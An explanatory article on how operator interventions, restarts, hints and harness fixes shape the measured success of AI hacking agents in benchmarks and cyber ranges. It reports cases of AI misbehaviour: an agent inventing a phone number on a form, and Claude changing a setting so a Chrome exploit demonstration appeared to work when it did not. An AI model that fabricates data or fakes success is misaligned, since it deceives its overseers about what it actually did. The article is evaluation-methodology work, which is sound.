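# Human interventions, restarts and manual fixes during tests of AI hacking agents

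## How an offensive agent test runs and where people can step in

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to automate this work with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program, the harness, turns that text into commands, runs them with hacking tools and feeds the results back. Universities, companies and government institutes now test such agents, partly to learn what a new model could do in an attacker's hands, and they usually publish the outcome as a success rate. That rate may not show what the agent can do alone, because a test can last for hours, parts of it break, and the person in charge can often step in and fix them.

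### The loop

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The operator, who runs the test, starts it by giving the agent a prompt, typically with the target's address, a goal and a few rules. The model responds with an action, for instance a port scan, which lists the services that a machine offers to the network. The harness carries out the scan and returns the output, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit. A transcript records the messages, commands, outputs and errors.

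Tests may limit the steps an agent takes, the time it has or the tokens it uses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, allows 150 steps for breaking into a website and 500 for moving through the internal machines behind it, with two hours for each. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its shorter tasks and up to 100 million for its simulated networks. AISI acknowledges that results under the lower cap understate what models can do, but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time.

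### What the agent attacks

The smallest kind of target is the capture-the-flag task, a puzzle in which the agent exploits a planted weakness to reach a secret string, the flag. The XBOW benchmark has 104 of these, all on websites. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical XBOW task takes one to three steps. Models are starting to reach the maximum score on tests of this sort. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to complete every task in CyBench, another such collection.

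A vulnerable machine is a whole computer, usually a virtual one, with several services and often a few misleading clues. Training sites such as HackTheBox and VulnHub supply these machines. The agent has to break in and then gain access to root, the account with full control.

The largest targets are cyber ranges. NIST, the US standards institute, describes them as simulated networks whose hosts and vulnerabilities form an attack chain, starting when the attacker already has network access. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes to complete its fastest run there, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

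### How testers score a run

Testers want proof before they count a run as a full success. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) accepted verified root access, the contents of a named file or direct evidence that the agent had run its own code on the target, but not the agent's own claim that it had succeeded.

Many agents fail partway through a test, so testers also score subtasks. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided 13 machines into 182 subtasks. They started from standard solutions, then had three certified penetration testers attack the machines independently and adjusted the lists where another route worked. GPT-4, without any special harness, finished 5 of the 13 machines but 95 of the 182 subtasks. Lovelace and colleagues used a checklist of 14 steps for each of two machines and also gave credit for other valid routes.

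However, subtasks can require different amounts of work. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps of The Last Ones take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the range in one of ten attempts, according to NIST.

An agent's success rate depends on whether testers count runs or machines. In 2024 Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT five times on each of ten HackTheBox machines. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 runs (34%) and solved five of the ten machines at least once (50%). The researchers chose to count machines, so Agile, solved in two of five runs, counts as much as Sau, solved in all five.

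If every run has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.4, the rate on Agile, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so an agent that fails most of its runs will still nearly always get credit for the machine. Best-of-three scoring works the same way with *k* = 3. The gap between best and average results can be small. The research system that Deng and colleagues built in 2026 peaked at 91% on XBOW and averaged 89%.

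Evaluators can also disagree about how many runs to count. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes reported that an infrastructure problem halted the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if evaluators exclude the halted run and 92% if they count it as a failure.

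### PentestGPT in 2024: a person at the keyboard

PentestGPT shows how much the operator's role has changed. The 2024 version uses three separate model sessions, none of which can access the target. The reasoning session keeps the overall plan in a "Pentesting Task Tree", an outline of what the agent has tried, what it has found and what remains. The generation session turns one task from the tree into exact commands, and the parsing session condenses the long output of hacking tools.

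Deng and colleagues illustrate one pass through the loop with the HackTheBox machine Carrier. The tree shows three open ports, and the only task is to identify the services behind them. The generation session expands that task into steps and writes a command for the scanner nmap. A person runs the command, copies the output back and labels it as tool output. The parsing session shortens the output, the reasoning session updates the tree, and a check confirms that only the lowest entries have changed. Two new tasks appear, one on the web server and one on the remote-login service, SSH. The reasoning session picks the web server because web services are more often vulnerable, and the person receives the next command to type.

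The test protocol determines what such a person may add. In their first experiments, on models without PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues told the testers to execute every command exactly, even obviously wrong ones, and to report the result without comment. The testers still had some room for judgement. They used their own expertise to operate tools with graphical interfaces, then described each step in words, and they adjusted instructions that fitted an older version of a tool. PentestGPT itself also has an "active feedback" feature that lets the user question the plan and order changes to it.

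Lovelace and colleagues used this older design again in 2026 with the model Kimi K2.5. They limited the operator to running the proposed commands and returning the full output, including errors, without interfering with the plan.

### PentestGPT in 2026: a controller in charge

The maintained version runs its own commands. (It is not the same thing as "PentestGPT v2", the research system from the 2026 paper, nor as the fixed sequence of reconnaissance, exploit and walkthrough that Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* describes, which also works without a human in the loop.) At its centre is a controller, ordinary program code with no model inside. The PentestGPT documentation sets out the cycle:

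1. The controller reads the state of the run from a database and gives a short extract to the Supervisor, a fresh model session.
2. The Supervisor proposes at most one new task and selects one that is ready, or proposes that the goal has been reached. Tasks have fixed types, such as "enumerate", "test" and "exploit".
3. The controller checks the decision and hands the task to the Executor, another fresh session with access to the tools.
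4. The Executor runs the commands and returns a result.
5. The controller accepts an observation as evidence only if it matches an unbroken stretch of real output. It saves the new state and starts again.

The agent's memory is in the database rather than the conversation, which makes interruptions easier to recover from. After a failure, the controller retries automatically only if the failed step left no record of an outside action, because repeating an attack that already ran could change the target twice. A person can also resume an interrupted run from the saved state if the goal, model, budgets and other settings are unchanged.

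In the tests by Lovelace and colleagues, the newer system with Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three machines in every run they counted, while the older one with Kimi K2.5 solved only the easiest. The model, the harness and the operator's role all differed between the two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

### Why long runs break

Some failures come from the test environment, such as when a service on the target does not start, a network route drops or the whole host crashes. The host crashed in one of Lovelace and colleagues' three exploratory runs on Enigma, a longer HackTheBox machine. They resumed on a fresh copy, and the rollback removed an exploitation task that the agent had selected before the crash. The target's starting state also matters. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model benefiting from the progress a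 different model had made on a system, which is a good reason to restore targets before each run.

Tools can also hang, as when a program that guesses passwords from a long list runs for hours without a useful result. With the older PentestGPT, Lovelace and colleagues stopped any command still running after 30 minutes, or sooner if its output showed sustained failure, and the operator told the model why.

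The company that hosts the model can also interrupt a test. It may refuse requests that look like hacking, which ended some of the team's early runs before Anthropic approved the team for security work. It may also limit usage. The Enigma runs were too long for a single usage window, so the researchers had to resume them across several.

The loop can also break down while every machine is working. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and earlier findings drop out when the window fills. The older PentestGPT in these tests kept about forty messages. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that lost context was the most frequent cause of failure, with 74 cases over 195 trials. Context windows have grown a great deal since, but forgotten context still accounted for 18% of 200 failed runs by five systems in the 2026 paper.

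Agents also repeat themselves. On the machine Tr0ll, the older PentestGPT spent roughly ten rounds trying to guess an SSH password, although it had already found the directory containing a file whose name was the password. Lovelace and colleagues call this a stall, a sustained period in which the agent finds nothing new and tries no different approach. Swapping one wordlist for another does not count as a different approach. Deciding that a run has stalled takes human judgement, and an operator who is watching may be tempted to help well before that point.

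### One run on a timeline

In this invented example, an agent attacks a single virtual machine that hosts a photo gallery. The agent runs its own commands and has two hours to read a file that only root can open. The operator does only what is needed to keep the run going, and the right-hand column lists the choices available at each point.

| Time | What happens | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
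| 0:05 | A port scan finds a web server and an SSH service. | Say nothing, or remark that the web server looks old. |
| 0:12 | A password-guessing tool starts on SSH and prints nothing. | Wait for the 30-minute limit, or kill the tool now. |
| 0:45 | The agent turns to the gallery. A malformed upload crashes the web server. | Restart the server, restore the whole machine, or end the run. |
| 0:55 | The server is back. The agent uploads a script and controls a minor account. | Say nothing, or confirm that this is the right track. |
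| 1:05 | The model's provider refuses a request. | Resend it, reword it, switch to an approved account, or end the run. |
| 1:20 | The network connection drops. The agent takes the silence for a firewall. | Reconnect, with or without an explanation to the agent. |
| 1:35 | The agent tries a fifth variant of the same failed route to root. | Let it continue, or mention the nightly backup script. |
| 2:00 | Time runs out. | Stop, or grant another half hour. |

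If the operator doesn't intervene, they record a failure at 0:45, because the crashed server was the only way in. If they restart the server, get past the refusal and reconnect the network, the agent gets its full two hours and may or may not find the backup script on its own. If they name the script for the agent, they probably record a success. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a score sheet that lists only the result.

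People also act before and after a run. Beforehand, they choose the target, write the prompt, install tools, arrange approved access and set the limits. These are test conditions, which testers can hold fixed across runs. An intervention is, roughly, a human act after the run has begun that changes what the agent sees, what it can do or whether the run continues. After the run, people can no longer help the agent, but they still read the transcript, check the proof, award credit for subtasks and decide whether the run counts.

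## What counts as a mid-run intervention

A human act during a run counts as an intervention if it affects the agent or the run. Restarting a crashed web server is an intervention, even if the operator never messages the agent. Reading the transcript live is not, because the agent would do the same thing if nobody were watching.

Researchers who work on other kinds of agent define the term more narrowly. *HERA* (2026), a test of an agent that measures quantum devices, counts every message the operator sends after granting the agent autonomy, "however minor", except a message resent without new content because the model's provider had an outage. A repair made without messaging the agent would not count. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working alongside a web-browsing agent and defined an intervention as an unbroken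 stretch in which the person takes the actions. Ten clicks in a row therefore count as one intervention, and a hint without a click doesn't count.

The wider definition covers all of these, but it also puts a restored network connection in the same category as a leaked password. It is useful only when divided into narrower categories.

### Kinds of intervention

The examples below imagine an operator in a run like the one on the photo gallery.

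| Kind | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Carries out the agent's command or reports a result, without adding a choice | Types the port scan and pastes back the full output |
| Repair | Restores a target, tool or connection to its intended state | Reconnects the dropped network |
| Correction | Changes a command that the agent wrote so that it will run | Adds a missing quotation mark |
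| Steering | Gives the agent information or direction bearing on the solution | Mentions the nightly backup script |
| Approval | Allows or refuses an action that the agent has proposed | Lets the agent overwrite a file on the server |
| Stopping | Ends a command or the whole run | Kills the password-guessing tool |
| Restart | Begins the task again after abandoning a run | Resets the machine and sends the opening prompt again |
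| Resume | Continues an interrupted run from its saved state | Reloads the session after a provider's usage limit |

These names describe what the person does, not how much it helped. An operator who "corrects" a password-guessing command by swapping in a better wordlist has also steered the agent. Three tests help tell such acts apart.

### Three tests

It matters whether a human action during a run carries information about the solution. One way to check is to ask whether someone who knew nothing about hacking and had never read a walkthrough of the machine could have done the same thing. Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) used a similar standard in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, when they ran the older PentestGPT on 13 VulnHub machines. Where a person had to carry out a step and interpret the result, one of their 25 rules allowed only tasks that need no knowledge of penetration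 testing.

However, the same rule partly offsets this, because it lets the operator choose a scanning command that will succeed when the agent lists many as options. Suppose the agent lists eight commands and only one works. An agent that picked at random, without repeats, would find it within five tries (the usual limit in that study) 5 times out of 8. If the operator chooses, the agent gets the right command every time, even though the operator types only what the agent wrote.

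Interventions differ in whether the run would have continued without them. If the network goes down and nobody reconnects it, the agent cannot succeed, however capable it is. An operator who reconnects it reveals nothing about the solution, but the result still depends on them. When an operator steers the agent with a hint, the run would usually have continued without it, but in a worse direction.

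Whether an action counts as a mid-run intervention depends partly on whether the operator timed it according to the agent's progress. An operator who restores a crashed server as soon as it goes down treats every run alike. If the operator first checks whether the agent is close to root access and abandons the runs that look hopeless, the success rate goes up even though the agents get no new information. Timing can also work as a hint. If an operator interrupts only when the agent is on the wrong track, the agent can infer from an interruption that it should change course, and from a long silence that it should keep going.

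### Describing a screen in words

Some hacking tools are mainly graphical, so a text-only agent needs someone to describe what they show. Deng and colleagues told the models to avoid such tools where possible. When a model had to use one, the tester described each step and repeated it if the model objected. Lovelace and colleagues also had the operator describe what appeared on screen.

The run can't continue without this help, and the agent's own command determines when it comes, so I would judge it by how much information it carries. A web page contains hundreds of details, and a tester describing it mentions only a few. A tester who writes "a login form, with a version number in the footer" has picked out the version number, which is what an expert would look for. The same can happen with plain text. Isozaki and colleagues report that in a public demonstration of PentestGPT on the machine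 Jarvis, the demonstrator found the most useful part of the terminal output and gave that to the agent. I would count such selection as steering, even when the description is accurate.

Isozaki and colleagues had the operator paste in a web page's full HTML, which closed part of the gap between the screen and the operator's description of it. A screenshot does the same for a model that can read images. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that many weaknesses appear only through graphical interfaces, particularly on websites. A person who describes such an interface to the model may be supplying part of the skill that the test is meant to measure.

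### Completing a command with a missing address

Suppose the agent writes a scan command but leaves out the target's address. This slip is realistic, since Isozaki and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 never remembered which address to use. If the opening prompt names a single target, an operator who fills in the address reveals nothing about the solution. The run would also have continued without the operator's help, because the agent could read the error from the failed command and try again.

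Filling in the address still saves the agent a try, which can decide the outcome of a step when the agent has only five. It also hides a memory lapse, a common reason runs fail. On a network with several machines, filling in the address is plainly steering, because the person doing it chooses what the agent attacks next.

The cleanest protocol is for the operator to run the model's command as written and return any error. Deng and colleagues required this, apart from adjustments for tool versions. Isozaki and colleagues let the operator return the error through PentestGPT's "discuss" function, without hints, and the model could then correct the command without using up a try. The operator adds no information, but the mistake doesn't count against the model's score. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes even looser protocols in earlier work, where the operator was free to fix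 errors in the model's commands.

### Stopping a slow command: the executor-only rule

Lovelace and colleagues set one of the stricter rules for human operators. The operator only carries out steps and leaves every choice about the plan to the model.

The operator can also stop a command, and this happens automatically after 30 minutes. Before then, the operator may stop it only if its output clearly shows that the attempt keeps failing, for instance because connection errors recur or the tool keeps getting slower. The operator must not consider how promising the strategy looks. The operator also tells the agent why the command ended.

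The 30-minute limit requires almost no judgement, because anybody with a clock would stop the command at the same moment. The early stop requires more, because the rule doesn't specify a number of errors or a rate of decline. One operator might step in after four minutes and another after twenty. Some errors are also temporary, as when an agent's scan overloads a service that would recover if left alone. An operator who thinks guessing passwords is hopeless may also watch that command more closely than others, and so notice a pattern of failure sooner, without breaking the rule.

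The explanation also leaves room for judgement. "Stopped after 30 minutes" describes the test's limits, but "Stopped because the server has locked you out" gives the agent a diagnosis it might not have reached from the same output.

The transcripts suggest that the operators avoided intervening in the agent's strategy. On Tr0ll they let it keep guessing SSH passwords, and on Bob, another practice machine, they let it spend about six rounds on variations of one failed route to root. An operator who felt free to steer would probably have intervened in either case. The rule seems to have stopped the operators from helping with planning, but it left them some discretion in deciding when a command had failed.

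A written threshold, such as 50 connection errors in a row, would remove most of that choice. Explicit rules appear to help in practice. Isozaki and colleagues, who had two researchers run their tests, report that they sometimes had to spell out a rule before different testers acted consistently.

Other teams have used different limits. Wang, Shi and colleagues ended any step that stalled for more than two hours and counted it as a failure. Isozaki and colleagues told operators to report that password guessing had failed if it had run for five minutes or more without success, or if the password was not in the wordlist. Only an operator who knows the password can apply the second condition. The report is true, and the agent would have found out eventually, but the operator has used the solution to spare it a long wait.

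### Typing "continue" and answering questions

Wang, Shi and colleagues found that two coding agents, Codex and Gemini Code Assist, often paused to ask a person for a decision, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

Typing "continue" in reply usually gives the agent no information about the solution, but the run might have ended there without it, so it is an intervention and *HERA*'s strict rule would count it. The rule's exemption for a message resent after an outage also makes sense, because the agent did not stop on its own. Under the wider definition, the resend still counts as a resume because a human acted to keep the run going.

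An operator who types "continue" only when the agent's plan looks good is approving some plans and vetoing others. Sending the same reply every time avoids this, and a harness could do it automatically. For systems that could not run without a person, Wang, Shi and colleagues let the operator select default options, run the commands provided and report what happened, without offering outside knowledge.

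When the agent asks a real question, the person still chooses what to say, even though the agent chose when to ask. If the agent asks whether an address is in scope, the operator can repeat what the prompt said. If it asks whether to pursue the upload form or the SSH service, any answer except "you decide" is steering. An operator can also pass on expert knowledge by giving permission. In one *HERA* run, the agent continued after the operator judged a leakage in the device acceptable and granted autonomy again. A person without the relevant training could not have made that judgment.

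A reminder is harder to classify, because it gives the agent nothing new but does make up for a failure to keep track of things. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent asked for help when it couldn't find credentials that it already had. Once prompted, it found a key in the expected place and carried on. The researchers counted this failure as a limitation of the agent.

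An agent that asks fewer questions isn't always more capable, either. In the same run, Apple's form required a phone number and the agent invented one. The researchers had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable human help, and they suggest this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

Instructions to the agent can also conflict with a claim of full autonomy. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that the operator sends one message per session and that the agent does everything afterwards without human intervention. But under its standing prompt, the agent must pause for direction when attack paths carry different risks and get confirmation before any destructive action. If an agent follows those instructions, someone has to answer or the run stalls. Readers need to know how often the agents paused and what happened next.

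### Rebooting a target that the agent crashed

Rebooting a crashed target counts as a repair, whatever caused the crash, because it returns the target to its intended state. But the cause affects how much credit the agent should get for a later success. If a lab fault caused the crash, the reboot restores the conditions the testers meant to provide. If the agent crashed the target with a malformed upload, the reboot also undoes the agent's mistake.

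Testers can't always tell which of these happened. When the harness crashed in the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues classed the crash as an infrastructure problem but said this was a judgement call. This decision is likely to be harder in a hacking test, because attacks often break the systems they touch.

A reboot is arguably realistic, since the owners of a real website would restart it, but they might also read the logs and fix the weakness, and a test operator does neither. An operator who tells the agent "your upload crashed the server" also confirms that the upload reached something fragile, while a silent reboot reveals little. A reasonable protocol would record the apparent cause of each crash and restore every crashed target after the same delay, without comment, so that the decision to restart would not depend on how well the agent was doing.

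### A script in the operator's place

Many of these acts could be automated. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, includes two examples. One script sends the agent the elapsed time at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its time limit. Another sends a message when processor use falls below 50%, at most once every five minutes.

That paper calls these features interventions, but no person acts during the run. If the testers finalize the script beforehand and use it in every run, it is a test condition, like the time limit. It also passes the timing test in a way that a person can't, because it may respond to what the agent does but will respond the same way every time.

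Some scripts still give the agent information about the solution. A reminder of the time doesn't, because it would be equally useful on any target. But a script that detects repeated SSH guesses and suggests looking at the web server gives hacking advice, and if its author wrote it after watching agents fail on Tr0ll, it gives advice about Tr0ll. A result obtained this way should be credited to the model and the script together. The division of work between model and script also changes over time. Wang, Shi and colleagues saw the coding agent Claude Code notice stalled commands and kill them itself, a job that Lovelace and colleagues gave to a person.

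### One-time fixes and help in every run

People sometimes write such a script, or an equivalent instruction, halfway through a run. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, propose a way to account for this. Their system carries out computational research on materials, and they tested it in a single run of several weeks on copper-zinc alloys. The agent made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times. The researchers divide the total, *H*, into two parts:

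*H* = *H*_cap + *H*_run

*H*_cap counts one-time fixes that become part of the system. After each one, the team wrote the fix into a "skill", a reusable procedure that the agent can call on later. There were four: a rule for matching calculations to hardware, limits on which processes the agent may kill, a way to resume from a damaged checkpoint, and a threshold for rejecting calculations in which the alloy's surface had rearranged itself. *H*_run counts the help that the researchers expect every run to need. It covers the other twelve: the initial research goal, two changes of direction and nine approvals. (The initial goal came before the work started, so in a hacking test it would count as a test condition.)

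The case for counting fixes and oversight separately is that they mean different things to someone who wants to use the system. The finished version includes the four fixes, so the user doesn't have to make them again, but the twelve acts of oversight would recur each time. Including the fixes in the total would add 0.4 interventions per run over ten runs, making the system look more dependent on people than it will be in use. The same reasoning applies to hacking agents. If an operator notices that the agent mistakes a dropped connection for a firewall and adds automatic reconnection to the harness, it would be odd to count that fix against every later run.

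The evidence for the split is thin so far. Fei and colleagues report that none of the four problems came back after the fix, but they observed this within the same run and acknowledge that they have only one run. Nobody has shown that the fixes carry over to a new project, or that a new project wouldn't need four more. Some of the labels are also generous. One of the nine approvals was choosing which research proposal to pursue, and the threshold for rejecting calculations removed eight results from the set behind the paper's conclusions. Both involve scientific judgement, so by the information test they look more like steering.

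A more serious objection is that the split can hide what people learned from the test tasks. Suppose an agent fails on the photo gallery, and the operator adds a skill that reads "check nightly backup scripts before trying anything else". On the next attempt, the agent reaches root and the operator does nothing. *H*_run is zero for that attempt, even though the agent had the same hint the operator could have typed during the run.

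Research on automatic changes to harnesses suggests this risk is real. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied systems in which a model repeatedly rewrites the harness after seeing earlier attempts. Even when the model could use the tasks' own answer checks, the rewritten harnesses averaged only 69.7% on 89 command-line tasks, against 67.6% for the original. They also generalised poorly to held-out tasks. The researchers conclude that tuning and scoring on the same tasks overstates the improvement. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks.

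Some harness fixes improve success on tasks beyond those that prompted them. In *Harness-R1* (2026), different models each saw the same ten failures and wrote one patch for the harness. Patches from a model trained to write them raised success on the remaining tasks by 8.9 percentage points, while patches from two leading general models lowered it on average. This evidence is indirect because models rather than people wrote the patches, and the tasks were not penetration tests.

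Testers can therefore check whether a fix belongs to the system or to the test. They can freeze the harness, list each fix with the run that prompted it, and then measure success on machines that weren't used to develop the fixes. An automatic reconnection should help on those machines as much as it did on the photo gallery, while the advice about backup scripts will help only on machines that have one.

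## Operators who steer the agent

Few researchers have measured how much steering, such as the tip about backup scripts, changes results, because that requires two sets of runs that differ only in the help given. In the clearest published comparison of an agent with and without a human guide, something else differed too.

### The same model, alone and with a guide

In *AUTOPENBENCH*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) built 33 hacking tasks and gave them to two agents. Both agents used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and could run any command from a machine stocked with hacking tools. Twenty-two of the tasks are exercises typical of a first security course. The other 11 reproduce real vulnerabilities published between 2014 and 2024, all with ready-made exploits in Metasploit, a standard toolkit. Every task ends with a flag for the agent to find. The agents had 30 steps for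 each exercise and 60 for each real vulnerability.

The autonomous agent received each task in full at the start, worked alone, and solved 7 of the 33 tasks (21%). A person planned for the assisted agent, which solved 21 (64%).

The person did not run the agent's commands, as the operator of the older PentestGPT does. They worked in a cycle:

1. The person writes a sub-task, such as identifying the target and its services.
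2. The agent works on it alone until the model judges it complete or a step limit stops the attempt.
3. The agent writes a report on what it did and found.
4. The harness erases the agent's working memory and puts the report in its place.
5. The person reads the report and writes the next sub-task.

Some of these sub-tasks gave the agent almost no new information. In one exercise, the person told the agent to find the target, then to get in as the user "student", then to look for a weak configuration. The autonomous agent's prompt for that exercise already included nearly all of this, so the person had mostly split one instruction into steps. Other sub-tasks revealed much more. In one example, the person told the agent that it had made a mistake in exploiting a particular program, did not yet have root access and should correct the mistake. This confirmed that the agent was on the right attack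 route and corrected its belief that it had finished.

The benefit varied a lot between types of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (weak passwords, wrong permissions) | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 (80%) |
| Web security | 7 | 2 (29%) | 4 (57%) |
| Network security | 6 | 3 (50%) | 4 (67%) |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) |
| All exercises | 22 | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) |
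| Real vulnerabilities | 11 | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) |
| Total | 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

The real vulnerabilities account for half of the extra successes. Working alone, the agent often failed to recognise the application because it relied only on the scanner's description of each service. It got past this stage on only 55% of the real targets. With a guide, it found the vulnerability on all 11 and exploited nine, though it ran out of steps on one of the nine before submitting the flag. Metasploit already contained the exploits, so a large part of the job was finding the vulnerability.

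In cryptography, the agent had already identified the weakness in each encryption scheme by itself but couldn't turn that into a solution, and a guide couldn't easily help with that. With help, it solved one more task, where it had previously recovered the key but left off the last two characters. On one of the web exercises, the agent kept trying an attack meant for a different kind of database query, even with a person directing it. The categories are small, but they suggest that steering helps an agent that lacks direction more than one that lacks skill.

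These scores are out of date because they come from a 2024 model, and newer models have completed entire collections of similar puzzles without help. The comparison is still useful for what it shows about measuring help.

### Why the gap is not the value of a hint

The 43-point gap between the two agents reflects more than human guidance, because the assisted agent also had its memory wiped after every sub-task. Gioacchini and colleagues credit part of the improvement to these wipes, which removed uninformative text from the model's input. Forgotten context is a common reason for failed runs, so the effect could be large. A harness could wipe the memory without human involvement.

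The comparison also assumes that the guide knows the vulnerabilities, as Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AutoPenBench*, the version of the study that appeared a year later. They leave other kinds of human support for future work. A guide who knows that the weakness is on a particular system can use a neutral-sounding instruction like "Keep exploring the system" to steer the agent away from giving up and looking elsewhere, without revealing the answer. A penetration tester facing an unfamiliar network wouldn't have this knowledge, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that 64% points to a viable way of deploying such agents.

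The guide also checked the agent's work. An agent that mistakenly acts as if it has root access will go on to the next stage and fail there unless somebody corrects it. Such corrections are valuable, but they differ from suggesting ideas, and a program could make some of them by testing whether the agent has root.

The scores are also subject to chance because they appear to come from one run per task. When the researchers ran the autonomous agent ten more times on an exercise it had failed, it found the weakness in three of those runs. With only 33 tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs would shift either score by several points, though a shift of 43 points is very unlikely.

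A cleaner experiment would use four groups: no changes, memory wiping only, human sub-tasks only, and both. A fifth group, guided by someone who had never seen the solutions, would show how much of the human contribution came from knowing them.

### What fixed hints are worth

*AgentCyberRange* comes closer to a controlled measurement. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, and only the information in the prompt differs between them.

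| Level | Website tasks | Internal-network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The site's address | The address of the entry machine |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of vulnerability on each page | Also specific known vulnerabilities, or details such as where to find leaked passwords |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex harness, was the strongest system in the study. When given the least information, it succeeded on 16.1% of the website tasks and 31.7% of the internal-network tasks, averaged over three attempts. More concrete hints raised these rates to 33.0% and 46.3%.

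Every system received these same hints in its opening prompt, so they count as test conditions, not rescues by an operator. The comparison is more informative than the one in AutoPenBench because the model, harness, tools and step limits stayed the same.

Again, telling the agents which pages were vulnerable helped most, raising success by up to 21.8 percentage points. Adding the type of vulnerability helped less, and less consistently. This fits how the agents failed, mostly by staying on the obvious pages. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away.

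A map of the internal networks did little to help several systems, which still had to work out which machine was weak, reach it and chain several attacks together. Naming the specific weaknesses helped more clearly. A hint seems to help when it removes the obstacle stopping the agent, and may otherwise do nothing, even if it is true and relevant. GPT-5.5 missed two-thirds of the website vulnerabilities even with the extra hints, so a lack of information was not its only limitation.

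Repeated attempts can make up for much of the missing information. With no extra hints, GPT-5.5 scored 28.2% on websites and 43.9% on internal networks when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Those scores are close to its average for a single attempt with the hints. Three attempts use about three times the computing power of one, and they help only if there is a way to tell which attempt worked.

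The effect of an operator's live hint could be larger or smaller than these numbers, which don't measure it directly. An operator speaks after watching the agent get stuck, so a single sentence can address the exact obstacle and, in a long chain of steps, may make all the later ones possible. But the most generous prompts in *AgentCyberRange* disclose weaknesses across a whole network at once, which is more than most operators would reveal.

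### Twenty hours of help over a week

Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (April 2026) describes how an employee of the security company steered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a working attack on an outdated version of the Chrome browser. The project took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283 in model fees. The employee also spent about 20 hours getting Claude out of dead ends.

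Claude worked through 22 sessions and tried 27 approaches that failed. The author watched for loops and killed sessions that looked hopeless. After repeated failures, the author assigned Claude a vulnerability instead of letting it choose. Claude had already examined that vulnerability but hadn't realised it was the easier option. The attack also needed a second vulnerability, which the author picked from a public list.

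The author calls this role "purely operational", meaning that they noticed when Claude was stuck, ended unproductive sessions and nudged it towards better targets. They say they never explained how to exploit anything and never touched the debugger, the tool for inspecting a program while it runs. This seems a fair description of who did the hands-on work, because Claude wrote the attack and the author only sent it messages.

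It is much less accurate about who made the decisions. Somebody with no knowledge of hacking could probably have ended a session in which Claude had repeated itself for hours, but could not have looked over a list of browser vulnerabilities and seen which one Claude would be able to exploit. The author could, and mentions knowing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities that Claude had failed on. Choosing a target is a central part of this kind of work, so "nudging it toward more promising targets" is steering.

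Other parts of the account describe more substantial help, which amounts to expert diagnosis even though the author sent it as text messages. When Claude got stuck on something the author didn't understand either, the author stopped to study it, worked out where Claude had gone wrong and guided it forward. They describe this as some of the most time-consuming work in the project. They also write that Claude rarely recovered by itself and that they had to step in with "very specific direction".

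The remaining help was more general. The author kept reminding Claude to check facts with the debugger instead of guessing. That is good advice on almost any target and could have gone into the opening prompt. The author also caught Claude changing a setting to make the demonstration appear to work without a real exploit, which an automatic check could have detected.

To the author's credit, the post doesn't present the result as autonomous. It gives the hours, the number of failures and reasons Claude couldn't have managed alone. Without that evidence, a reader couldn't reject the phrase "purely operational".

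The case is weaker evidence of how much the steering mattered. The attempt succeeded after the author took over choosing the vulnerability, which suggests that the choice was important. But Claude's earlier exploration had helped identify the candidate, and nobody ran a comparison in which Claude went on choosing for itself. The help was expensive. The author suggests valuing their own effort at $4,000, which would be nearly two-thirds of the total cost of $6,283 and would be missing from any figure that counted only model fees.

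### Hundreds of attempts in place of an operator

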